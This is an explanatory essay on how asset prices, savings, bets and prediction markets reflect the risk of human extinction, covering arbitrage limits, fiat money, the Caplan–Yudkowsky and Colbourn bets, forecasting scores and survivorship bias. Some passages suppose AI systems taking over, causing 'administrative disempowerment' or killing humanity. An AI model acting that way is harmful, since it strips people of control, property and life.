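These figures rest on the assumption that each buyer's knowledge is independent of the others'. If everybody reads the same news, a buyer who knows can be more confident that the next one will too. In *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, Allen, Morris and Shin (2006) show that the price can lose touch with what people think a claim is worth when their beliefs differ. In their simplest example, the price is then today's average guess of tomorrow's average guess, and so on. If everyone holds the same belief, this problem disappears.

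Suppose public information suggests that the five-owner claim is perfectly safe. Traders also have private evidence, which is equally reliable and on average suggests the true loss of 20%. The fifth buyers weight the two equally, so they estimate a 10% loss and pay 10% less. The fourth buyers would also estimate a 10% loss, so they expect the fifth buyers' private evidence to average 10%. They expect the fifth buyers to give that evidence half the weight and pay 5% less, so they pay 5% less themselves. The discount halves with each earlier sale, so the first buyers pay only 0.6% less, although everyone is rational and half the evidence points to danger. A public warning could therefore move the price much more than equally good evidence scattered among specialists.

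In the paper's full model, traders also learn from past prices but still give public information too much weight. Even so, Giovanni Cespa and Xavier Vives find that short-term trading does not necessarily make prices less informative, according to IESE Business School's *Traders' short-termism* (2017).

Trading costs can keep news of the danger out of the price. Suppose the market ignores the danger unless an informed trader borrows the claim, sells it, and buys it back 20 years later. Borrowing it costs 0.3% a year, or about 6% in total. Each trader thinks there is a 50% chance that the next one will know about the danger. A trader in year 60 can expect the price in year 80 to be 10% lower, on average, than it would be without the danger, so the bet is worth making. A trader in year 40 can expect a difference of at most 5%, which is less than the borrowing cost, so she does nothing, and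 neither does anyone before her. The danger therefore has no effect on the price for 60 years, even if someone knew about it from the start.

*Arbitrage Chains* (Dow and Gorton, 1993) studies a market in which each informed trader can hold a position only for a limited time. A trader with good news buys only if another informed trader is likely to have pushed the price up by the time she must sell. Traders therefore don't use information about a distant event until the event is close enough. For extinction, that may leave little time to act on the information.

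### Traders who cannot wait

A trader may also have to sell before others correct their mistakes. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) describes two assets that pay the same certain dividend. People can always exchange the first for a fixed amount of goods, so its price stays at $1. The second is in fixed supply. Everyone lives for two periods, buys assets when young, and sells them to the next generation when old. Some people are "noise traders", who misjudge next period's price by an unpredictable amount.

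A rational trader who sees the second asset selling for 90 cents knows that it is underpriced. But she will have to sell it to the next generation, who may undervalue it even more. Although the asset is otherwise as safe as the first, this risk from other people's opinions leads her to buy less than it would take to bring the price back to $1.

Lasting mistakes move the price more than temporary ones do, and someone who has never thought about extinction is making a lasting mistake. Suppose that half of all traders overestimate next period's price by 1 cent in every generation, and that the interest rate is 5%. The price then rises by 10 cents, because each generation can count on the optimism of the next. If those traders overestimate by an extra 10 cents in only one generation, that raises the price by less than 5 cents. Both figures leave out the discount that traders demand for the risk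 that optimism will change.

De Long and colleagues also show that prices get closer to the right level when rational traders have longer horizons, because they can wait for a mispricing to end. This helps only if the mispricing ends within their horizon, and investors could stay complacent about extinction until it happens.

Fund managers often can't wait for a trade to pay off, even if they want to. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) points out that the people who understand a trade usually need other people's money to make it. Their clients can't tell whether a loss came from bad luck or bad judgement, so they withdraw money after one.

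In the paper's numerical example, converted to dollars, an asset is worth $100, but mistaken investors have cut their demand for it, and its price would be $70 if no one else bought it. A group of funds spends its $20 on the asset, which raises the price to $90. Then the mistake gets worse and demand falls by another $10. If the funds still had $20 to invest, the price would be $80. But they have lost money on their holdings, and their clients withdraw more, which leaves them with about $16.40. The price drops to about $76.40, and the funds have to sell nearly 4% of their holdings when the asset is cheapest.

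A fund that feared extinction and had sold borrowed long-term bonds would face the same problem in reverse. If other investors bid the bonds up, its clients would leave and it would have to buy bonds back, which would raise their price further. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, clients who stayed would be rewarded because the asset is certain to return to its true value in the third period, but the fund that fears extinction can't promise its clients a date.

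Funds can forbid withdrawals, but clients don't like being stuck with a bad manager. Shleifer and Vishny mention hedge funds that lock money in for one to three years, and closed-end funds, which never have to return it. In 1993, closed-end funds held only about $20 billion of American shares, while ordinary mutual funds held $617 billion and private pension funds, which could usually withdraw money from their outside managers, held over $1 trillion.

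### Ordinary death and extinction

Economists use overlapping generations models to study economies that outlast the people in them. In these models, old people die, young people replace them, and each generation trades with the next. But in the simplest model Chow and colleagues use, one household represents everyone, so its death is the same event as extinction. For real people the two events are different, and Olivier Blanchard's 1985 model helps show why.

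Blanchard assumes everyone has the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age. If that chance is 2%, a student and a pensioner can both expect to live another 50 years. This is unrealistic, but it means people of all ages plan the same way. They put their savings into annuities, so an insurer keeps the money when they die and pays them a higher return while they live.

Suppose 1,000 people each put in $100, the interest rate is 3%, and 20 of them die during the year. The fund grows to $103,000, which the 980 survivors share, so each gets $105.10. The extra return makes up for the 2% chance that a saver will die before she can collect, so her own mortality gives her no reason to spend sooner.

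If there is instead a 2% chance that all 1,000 die together, the survivors get no extra return, because either nobody collects or all 1,000 share the $103,000 and get $103 each. They would be as willing to save as before only if the interest rate itself rose to about 5.1%.

Ordinary mortality does have a small effect on the interest rate in Blanchard's model, because the people who replace the dead start with no savings. If γ is 1, total consumption is constant and m is the yearly chance of death, then:

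r = ρ + m × (m + ρ) × (wealth ÷ yearly consumption)

If people discount the future by 1% a year, 2% of them die each year and wealth equals five years' consumption, the risk of ordinary death adds 0.3 percentage points to the interest rate, while a 2% annual risk of extinction adds a little over two.

Few people put all their savings into annuities, so an ordinary death usually leaves money for somebody else. Extinction cuts an investor's own life short and also leaves nobody to inherit her money or buy her assets.

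The years lost to extinction matter least to the very old. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises a 30-year-old's chance of dying next year from about 0.1% to 1.1%. For a 90-year-old, it might go from 15% to 16%. If she has no heirs, she has little new reason to spend her money sooner. Older people own a large share of all wealth, so this weakens the effect of extinction risk on prices.

Distant risks can still affect what an elderly investor will pay for an asset she never intends to sell, if she cares enough about her heirs. Suppose a 90-year-old saves for her grandchildren and cares about their spending as much as her own. She holds a bond that pays in 40 years. She will almost certainly be dead by then, but her death doesn't make the bond less useful to her family. A 1% yearly chance of extinction lowers the bond's value to them by about a third, so she takes that risk into account as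 a household that lives forever would.

Some bequests are accidental, however. A person may keep enough money to live to 100 and then die at 80, without caring who gets the rest. Studies of people who expect to die early give some idea of how closely saving depends on how long people expect to live.

Losing future buyers affects investors whether or not they have heirs. A 60-year-old who plans to fund her retirement by selling shares needs younger people to buy them. If those buyers fear they won't be able to resell the shares, they will offer her less.

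### Pension funds and endowments

A pension fund makes promises that last for decades, but extinction would cancel those promises along with its investments. Suppose a fund owes $1 million in 2070 and holds a bond that will pay $1 million that year. If everyone dies, the fund loses both the bond and the debt. If it sold the bond to give today's pensioners more and humanity survived, it couldn't pay what it owed. So the trustees should keep the bond however much they fear extinction, and their demand for bonds won't reflect the danger.

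An endowment is freer to respond because it doesn't owe anyone a fixed amount. If a university planned to spend 3% of its endowment every year, and its trustees then came to believe there was a 1% yearly chance of extinction, they should raise spending to about 4%, assuming γ is 1. They might have trouble defending this to donors who gave the money for future generations. Endowments are also among the outside investors that Shleifer and Vishny describe, who give money to specialists without knowing much about the specialists' markets, so even a university that plans for centuries can dismiss a manager after two bad years.

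### When everyone knows the final date

The earlier owners in the resale chain value the asset because of the $1,000 payment at the end. A pure bubble, by contrast, never pays anything, and people buy it only because they expect to resell it. Fiat money, which nobody promises to exchange for gold or anything else, is similar because people accept it only if they expect others to accept it later.

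If everyone knows when the world will end, fiat money should be worthless now. Uneasy Money's *The Paradox of Fiat Money* (2011) explains this argument and credits it to the economist Earl Thompson. Just before the end, nobody will accept money because they won't be able to spend it. People offered money slightly earlier will foresee this and refuse it too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier trade, back to the present.

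An asset with dividends keeps the value of those due before the end, as in the earlier case of a world with five years left. The table compares a certain end in 40 years with a 2.5% chance of extinction each year, which also means an average wait of about 40 years. It is based on an interest rate of 3% if there were no danger of extinction.

| Asset | World never ends | World certain to end in 40 years | 2.5% yearly chance of the end |
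|---|---|---|---|
| Token held only for resale | Possibly above zero | Zero | Possibly above zero |
| Share that pays $4 a year | $133 | $92 | $71 |
| Bond that promises $100 in 30 years | $41 | $41 | $19 |
| Bond that promises $100 in 50 years | $23 | Zero | $6 |

An uncertain date lowers the price of every bond but makes none worthless. The share's price falls further when the date is uncertain, because an early end would remove more value than a late one would add.

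A 60-year-old who plans to sell the share at 80 has to consider the end of the world even if she won't live to see it. If the world will end in 40 years, the share will sell for about $60 when she is 80, instead of $133.

If the end is certain but 100 years away, a share with constant dividends loses only about 5% of its value today. If its dividends grow by 2% a year, it loses 38%, because much more of its value comes from dividends in the distant future.

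### Why money still has value

Money has value even though astronomers expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable eventually. Economists have suggested several ways to block the reasoning that a future end makes money worthless. *Fiat Exchange in Finite Economies* (Kovenock and de Vries, 2002) explains that in Paul Samuelson's 1958 overlapping generations model, the generations never run out, so there is no last trade. It also mentions *Supernovas in Monetary Theory* (Faust, 1989), in which the world ends but time runs continuously, so there is always a later moment to trade before the end. This works less well in practice, because even a quick sale takes a few seconds.

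A government can also give money a use. Kovenock and de Vries quote Adam Smith's remark that a prince could give paper money value by requiring people to pay part of their taxes with it. People then have a reason to accept the money as long as the government collects taxes, and even in the last week someone might want it to pay a tax bill.

Kovenock and de Vries show that money can also have value in a finite economy if people don't know their own place in the sequence of trades. Suppose five people trade in a random order that none of them knows. Each has an 80% chance that someone will trade after her, so she may accept the money, although the last person won't be able to spend it. Camera and Vesely (2007) show that money can have value even when everyone knows the final date. In their model, what people do today can affect the resources available later, so a seller may accept money for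 her goods even though she has no reason to want it.

Most people who worry about extinction don't know the date. This uncertainty can keep money from losing its value in advance, but only if there is always some chance that someone will accept it later. If everyone is sure that the world will end at some point in the next 100 years, nobody will accept money at the very end of year 100, so nobody will accept it just before then, and so on back to the present.

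Even then, people who hold a token only for resale want compensation for the risk of extinction. If the interest rate would be 3% without that risk, and the yearly chance of extinction is 2.5%, the token's price has to rise by about 5.6% a year for as long as the world lasts. If the economy grows by only 2% a year, the tokens will eventually cost more than all the savings of the people who might buy them. Buyers who foresee this will stop buying earlier, and the price will collapse after all.

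A token with no other use could still have a positive price if its buyers expected to sell it before that point. The price would be good evidence that they didn't all believe in a fixed final date and reason backward from it, but not that they thought extinction was unlikely, since they might accept a high risk in return for a fast enough rise in price.

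## Bets and prediction markets on the end of the world

Some people have bet on extinction anyway, by paying the winnings in advance. The optimist gives the pessimist money now, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum later if the world still exists. If the world ends first, the pessimist will have had the use of the money.

The best-known bet of this kind is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI is likely to kill everyone. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) gives the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned AI" has ended the world before 1 January 2030.

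Most of the other terms define the end of the world. The world hasn't ended if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, so Caplan would win even after an AI takeover that left people alive. He also wins if somebody deliberately destroys the world with an AI under their control, though he couldn't collect. Because he couldn't collect after the world ended, he would have offered the same odds on its end from any cause. If Caplan dies, his heirs can collect. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir owes the money, provided the inheritance was more than $200.

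Greg Colbourn, an investor who expects AI to cause extinction soon, has since made two similar bets. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes sending €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for US inflation. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Colbourn $250 for his promise to pay $500, also adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030.

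### The odds behind an advance payment

Each bet is a loan that nobody has to repay if everyone dies. Suppose the optimist pays $1 and gets back k dollars after T years, and the ordinary real interest rate is r. If there were no danger, $1 now would be worth as much to the pessimist as (1 + r)^T dollars later. If she puts the chance of doom at p, she expects to repay (1 − p) × k. The two are equal when:

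p = 1 − (1 + r)^T ÷ k

In the 2017 bet, k is 2 and T is 13. At an interest rate of 2%, $1 grows to $1.29 in 13 years, so p is 1 − 1.29 ÷ 2, or 35%. The pessimist should accept these terms only if she thinks the probability of doom is higher than 35%.

| Bet | Real interest rate in the bet | Break-even chance of doom if r is 2% | If r is 5% | If r is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 5.5% a year | 35% | 6% | Below zero |
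| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 21% a year | 46% | 40% | 29% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | At least 19% a year | 46% | 39% | 27% |

The last row treats the bet as lasting four years, which is slightly too long. "Below zero" means the terms would suit even someone who was certain of survival. Caplan describes the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could double his money without betting against Yudkowsky.

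These percentages apply only to a pessimist who can't borrow at the ordinary rate. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at 2%, he would owe $129 in 2030 instead of the $200 he would owe Caplan, and extinction would cancel either debt. The bank loan would be better for him whatever he thought the chance of doom was. Caplan's alternative, investing the $100, also pays only if the world survives, so his choice doesn't depend on the chance of doom either. Two people who could borrow and lend at the same rate would have no financial reason to make this bet, however much they disagreed about extinction.

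Colbourn did have trouble borrowing. He explains in the discussion below Grilo's post that banks wanted a steady income, which he lacked, and that his loans against cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might rise above 15%. But even at 15%, a €10,000 loan would have grown to about €16,700 by the end of 2027, less than €20,000. He says his main motive was to show people how seriously he takes the danger.

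### Default, publicity and small stakes

Grilo had to consider whether Colbourn would pay. Grilo keeps his savings in a global share fund that he expects to earn about 5% a year after inflation, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000. The bet was therefore worth making if he expected to receive at least 60% of the €20,000, and he expected to receive 90%. He puts the yearly risk of extinction at about one in ten million, so almost none of his remaining doubt was about extinction.

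The possibility of default also makes the pessimist's acceptance weaker evidence that she expects doom. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that she won't repay even if the world survives, her break-even chance of doom on Colbourn's 2024 terms falls from 46% to about 10%. Collateral would remove this problem, but a pessimist who locks up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend before the end than if she had never made the bet. She could offer a house instead and go on living in it, but Colbourn had heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. He was willing to bet up to $250,000, and several people offered to bet against him, but guaranteeing the payout proved difficult.

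He also expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. On that assumption, the bet would be attractive even without any risk of extinction.

When stakes are small, publicity can matter more than the money. If the attention was worth $50 to Yudkowsky, the probability of doom at which he breaks even on the 2017 bet falls from 35% to 3%. So a $100 bet is poor evidence that somebody believes in doom.

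Failing to borrow heavily is poor evidence that somebody doesn't believe in AI doom. Caplan says he has never met a believer who claimed to be borrowing massively, and thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. But a believer may have good reason to borrow little. If she has a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of 2, earns $50,000 now and will earn the same later if she survives, sees a 60% chance of doom, and must repay double what she borrows, she does best to borrow only about $1,800, because she may survive and have to repay it.

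### Questions that can only resolve "no"

Forecasting platforms ask many people for a probability and later resolve the question, which means declaring the answer and scoring everyone. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Someone who believes the chance is p and forecasts f expects a penalty of:

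p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f²

This is lowest when f equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. But if the event is extinction, nobody will be alive to suffer the first penalty. Only (1 − p) × f² remains, and it is lowest when f is zero, whether p is 1% or 90%.

Some platforms acknowledge the difficulty. Good Judgment Open's *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022) warned forecasters that their answers would "not be scored." On Manifold, where people trade with play money, *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* resolves to "no" if at least one human is alive on 1 January 2030. When a trader asked whether it would resolve to "yes" if humanity went extinct, the question's creator said that was certainly the intention but couldn't promise to carry it out. The question counts only biological humans, so people who bet on extinction could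 collect if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers by then.

On Metaculus, where forecasters earn points instead of money, jzima (2017), in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, asks about extinction from any cause. lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, asks about near-extinction caused by AI. Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists a similar question on Manifold. These were the forecasts at the latest dates available:

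| Event before 2100 | Platform | Forecast | Participants | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans go extinct | Metaculus | 1% | About 1,700 | November 2025 |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | Metaculus | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
| AI wipes out humanity | Manifold | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |

The Manifold figure is for AI alone, yet it is 14 times the Metaculus figure for all causes. Arbitrage would normally close such a gap. But a trader who thinks 14% is far too high can only buy a "no" share for 86 mana and receive 100 in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. A trader who thinks it is too low can't collect if she is right, though she might first sell her shares to someone who agrees with her. A comment on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* describes such markets as "mana-weighted polls," which seems right.

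The forecasts aren't always consistent within a single platform either. A Manifold user multiplied five Metaculus forecasts together and got a 3.6% chance that AI would cause extinction this decade, while the Metaculus forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was only 1.4%.

Forecasters also disagree widely, which the headline numbers don't show. In January 2025, when 44 people had answered the question about AI and 5,000 survivors, the median forecast on Metaculus was 1% and the average was 19.1%. At least half of the forecasters were at 1% or below, so the others must have averaged 37% or more.

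### Smaller and earlier events

Real-money exchanges have many markets on dangers that traders would survive. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 risk-monitoring markets on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket. Trading in them totals $3.8 billion, but the median market has only $82,000. Exchanges consider some subjects too unpleasant for betting. According to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*, Polymarket removed a market on nuclear detonations within hours, after nearly $1 million of trading.

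In early 2026, Kalshi reported odds of over 30% that an AI-driven economic slump like the one the firm Citrini Research described would occur before July 2028. Traders had put more than $14 million into the question. The price measures fear of unemployment and falling share prices, and gives little information about the risk of extinction. A crash that stopped investment in AI might make extinction less likely.

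Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes another of his bets, which covers both very good and very bad outcomes. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The financial stakes are void if either man dies before the bet is resolved.

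Ignoring the wait, Karnofsky breaks even at a 1 in 6 chance, or 17%, if a dollar is equally useful to him whatever happens. If he expects the boom, and a dollar would be worth a quarter as much to him then, he needs a 44% chance to break even. If he expects the collapse, and a dollar would be worth twice as much, he needs only 9%. The bet measures the chance of an extreme change that both men survive, without distinguishing good changes from bad ones.

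Another approach is to ask about several sizes of disaster and extrapolate. Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, offers Manifold markets on different numbers of deaths from AI, on the theory that the chance of a disaster falls steadily with its size, as it does for wars and plagues. If traders gave a 20% chance of at least 10,000 deaths and a 5% chance of at least a million, continuing the pattern to eight billion would give about 0.3%.

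That calculation fails if AI either kills few people or kills everyone. Yudkowsky apparently made this objection in a comment on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, where he said AI was unlikely to kill half a billion people and leave Manifold able to pay. If there is an 8% chance that AI kills everyone and a 2% chance that it kills over 5% of humanity but most people survive, the total chance of "yes" is 10%. A trader should still pay only about 2.2% of the payout for "yes", which is the 2% chance divided by the 92% chance that she is alive to be paid.

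Forecasters can also look for warning signs that they can check within a few years. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, mostly AI specialists and forecasters, to find early questions whose answers would be most informative about later AI risk. It called the results conditional trees.

One example, from a tiny market, is Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human*. It gives a 34% chance that AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people if AI first causes an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030, and 8% if it doesn't. If the chance of the early event is 20%, the overall risk is 0.2 × 34% + 0.8 × 8%, or about 13%. By 2030, forecasters will know whether the 20% was right, but not whether the 34% and the 8% were, and most of the disagreement about AI concerns conditional estimates like these.

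### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to score forecasts without waiting for the event. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. They can calculate the scores as soon as everyone has answered, and a forecast of zero scores well only if the other group's median is close to zero.

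But people can agree without being right. In the paper's example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no forecaster gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, and expects hard work to lead everybody to the same number.

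Another problem is that a forecaster gains nothing from information the other group doesn't have. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams wouldn't help with a secret result inside an AI company.

The method did well in an experiment in which 1,284 people forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. On a standardised scale of error, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for a group competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, −0.52 for a group competing to match a panel of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), and −0.34 for a group with no reward for accuracy. When the researchers scored each person's whole range of estimates, matching the panel worked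 slightly less well than forecasting the outcome directly.

The panel earned its reputation on short-run questions, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. When forecasters are scored on how well they predict one another's answers, they can also agree on a wrong number. If the true risk were 5% but each expected the others to say 1%, they could all say 1% and get perfect scores. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) therefore call this kind of measure a silver standard in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, and recommend using it alongside early-warning questions whose outcomes can be observed.

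Another way to score an extinction forecast is to ask survivors later what the probability should have been. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* relies on a poll in 2100 about what probability people in 2023 should have given to extinction, or something worse, from AI before 2075. Seventeen traders had put the answer at 38%. Since the poll takes place only if humanity survives, it would measure how people judge the danger after escaping it.

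The largest attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters in 2022. They forecast events and one another's opinions. Their estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from about 1% to 6%, according to a comment on Manifold. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were in the long run. Reciprocal scoring would penalise them for that even if they were right about AI.

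When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with the extinction risk they forecast. So a good record on questions that can resolve gives little help so far in choosing between a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 20%.

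## What the return records of surviving markets leave out

Investors, like forecasters, have no past human extinction to learn from. They do have more than a century of stock market returns, but the longest and best-known records come from markets that lasted. If the data leave out markets that closed, the average return looks higher than what investors as a group received. Economists call this survivorship bias.

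Suppose 100 stock markets each start with a share index at $100. Every decade, each index rises or falls by $50 with equal probability, and a market closes for good if its index reaches zero. After ten years, 50 markets are at $150 and 50 are at $50. After twenty years, 25 are at $200, 50 are at $100 and 25 have closed. Investors as a group have gained nothing, but a historian who has data only on the 75 open markets finds an average of $133, a gain of 1.4% a year.

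Fifty markets halved in the first decade. Of these, 25 doubled in the second, and the other 25 went on to lose everything. The historian sees only the 25 that are still open, so buying after a crash looks certain to make money. Traders in a surviving market have likewise seen only crashes that ended in recovery, so they may learn to treat alarming news as a chance to buy.

Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, study these effects in general and find that survival creates a false link between risk and return. In the example, if the indexes moved by $25 a decade instead of $50, no market would close within twenty years and the historian would find no average gain. Comparing the two cases, he would conclude that riskier markets have higher returns. They also find that a surviving market's average return is higher early in its record than late. The 75 open markets fit this pattern,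 since none of them can reach zero in the third decade and so their average gain in that decade is nil.

### How much of the equity premium the bias explains

Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices for 39 markets from 1921 to 1996. American shares had the highest real return, 4.3% a year excluding dividends, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, $1 grows to about $24 at the American rate and $1.80 at the median rate. Much of the difference comes from choosing the best-performing market in hindsight, which creates a bias even if no market closes.

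Some of these markets closed for months or decades, so the average return depends on how researchers treat the gaps. According to Białkowski and Ronn (2014) in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, Jorion and Goetzmann spread the total change in price evenly over the gap if a market later reopened. If it never reopened, they assumed shareholders lost 75% in the month after the last recorded price.

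Białkowski and Ronn think Jorion and Goetzmann's method is too generous. They argue that shares are worthless to an owner without civil and human rights, so they set the value of the German market to zero when Hitler gained dictatorial powers in March 1933, and that of the French market to zero at the armistice of June 1940. When rights return, the country rejoins their index as a new market. Without adjusting for inflation, $1 invested outside the United States in 1921 grows to $102 by the end of 1996 with Jorion and Goetzmann's method and to $47 with Białkowski and Ronn's.

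Valuing shares at zero is accurate for owners whom the Nazis robbed or murdered, but many other shareholders kept their shares, and trading in Paris resumed in March 1941. Białkowski and Ronn accept that their method gives an upper limit on the losses. Even at that limit, most of the equity premium remains. For nine countries from 1900 to 2014, their method lowers the average premium over American Treasury bills from 6.7% to 6.3%. Without the United States, the average falls from 5.7% to 4.6%.

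Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, explain why the effect is fairly small. A large bias requires a high chance of market failure, and they consider the necessary chance unrealistic. Suppose surviving shares beat bills by a certain amount each year for 126 years, and that a failed market wipes out its shares but not its bills. The table gives the failure rate at which shares would have had no advantage on average:

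| Advantage of surviving shares, per year | Yearly failure rate that would explain it | Markets still open after 126 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 53% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 29% |
| 3% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 6% | 5.7% | 0.06% |

Białkowski and Ronn count 13 failures in 38 markets, or about one for every 180 years of market history. This failure rate, about 0.55% a year, could explain roughly half a percentage point of the premium.

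The longest records come from Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, whose data begin in 1900. Investment Officer reports from the 2026 edition of their yearbook that American shares have earned 6.6% a year after inflation, bonds 1.6% and Treasury bills 0.5%. Their earlier figures, which Białkowski and Ronn reproduce, put the average premium over bills from 1900 to 2010 at 7.2% in the United States and 5.9% worldwide. Using American data alone therefore overstates the worldwide premium by 1.3 percentage points. Summaries of these data can still favour markets that survived. The same yearbook, London Business School's *UBS Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, calls shares the engine of long-term returns across countries with continuous records, which excludes markets that closed for decades.

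If humanity had faced a 1% chance of extinction every year since 1900 and survived by luck, the record would overstate the average returns on both shares and bills by about one percentage point a year. The premium of shares over bills would therefore be almost unchanged.

### Owners who survived and lost everything

The revolutions in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 are the closest historical examples of investors who survived but lost their claims. Białkowski and Ronn write that both revolutions eliminated shareholders' property rights, for foreigners as well as citizens. Holders of Russian bonds fared no better than shareholders, so these losses explain less of the equity premium than they appear to in the table.

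The Shanghai exchange had already closed once, when Japanese forces arrived in December 1941. Trading resumed in 1946 and ended again in 1949. Communist forces took the city that May, and the present exchange did not open until December 1990. A shareholder who was 30 in 1949 would have been 71 by then, and her old shares gave her no stake in the new market.

Białkowski and Ronn distinguish these revolutions from governments such as Pinochet's in Chile, under which investors who stayed out of politics could expect to keep trading. Owners in revolutionary Russia and China could not secure their property by cooperating. This distinction matters for an AI takeover because obedience would protect shareholders only if the AI systems in charge had no other use for the companies' land and factories.

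Past expropriations are a weaker precedent for a worldwide takeover because investors could keep their wealth in other countries. A Russian who had moved money to New York before 1917 still had it afterwards, and an investor who held shares all over the world lost only the Russian ones. If markets worth a tenth of the world total had vanished at some point since 1900, the world's average return would be less than 0.1 percentage points a year lower. A worldwide takeover would leave nowhere safe to hold assets, so the small effect of past expropriations on global returns is little reason to expect small losses from a takeover.

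### Whether prices fell beforehand

If investors could see dispossession coming, prices should have fallen before it happened. Białkowski and Ronn had no Russian prices from 1917 or Chinese prices from 1949, so they studied two countries Germany conquered, Poland and France, and two that escaped conquest, Britain and Sweden. They converted prices to dollars, because a worried investor could have bought dollars instead.

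| Market | Period | Change in share prices | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | February to August 1939 | −23% | Conquest in September |
| France | End of April to end of May 1940 | −22% | Armistice on 22 June |
| Britain | February 1938 to July 1940 | −55% | Survival |
| Sweden | February 1938 to April 1940 | −36% | Survival |

Białkowski and Ronn conclude that investors in the Polish and French markets had no idea how likely defeat was or what it would mean. The markets that fell furthest were in the countries that survived. Jorion and Goetzmann had found that prices tended to decline steadily before a market closed, but their result was an average over many countries.

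"No inkling" seems too strong. If Polish investors expected to lose everything in a defeat and nothing otherwise, a 23% fall would mean that the risk-neutral probability of defeat had risen from zero to 23%. That is a serious warning, and one defeat can't show that the odds were wrong. But the same fall could also mean that investors were sure of a war that would cost them about a quarter of their wealth, and we can't tell from the prices which they expected.

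Investors also had poor information. In August 1939, Poland's most popular daily newspaper ran a headline about the "overwhelming military superiority" of the countries opposing Germany. British investors could watch France fall before their own danger peaked in the summer of 1940, which may be why their market reacted more. If the whole world faced an AI takeover at once, investors wouldn't have another country's defeat to learn from.

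### The anthropic shadow

A historian can correct for the 25 closed markets because people outside them kept records. Nobody would be left to record a human extinction, so every historian will find a past without one, however dangerous that past was. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people therefore underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have prevented their existence. The shadow is the set of past events that nobody could be alive to observe.

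Their basic example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving. On 1,000 planets like Earth, eruptions would strike 500 and people would survive on 50 of those, so 550 planets would still have people. Only 50 of these, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times as high as the survivors' records suggest.

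The gap grows as the catastrophe gets deadlier. A catastrophe that nobody survives never appears in a survivor's record, and Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on such a record. They apply this to particle accelerators, which physicists had argued are safe because cosmic rays have been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. Ćirković and colleagues reply that people would observe this whether or not such collisions were safe, because nobody would exist to observe anything if a collision had destroyed the Earth.

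### The objection that survival is evidence

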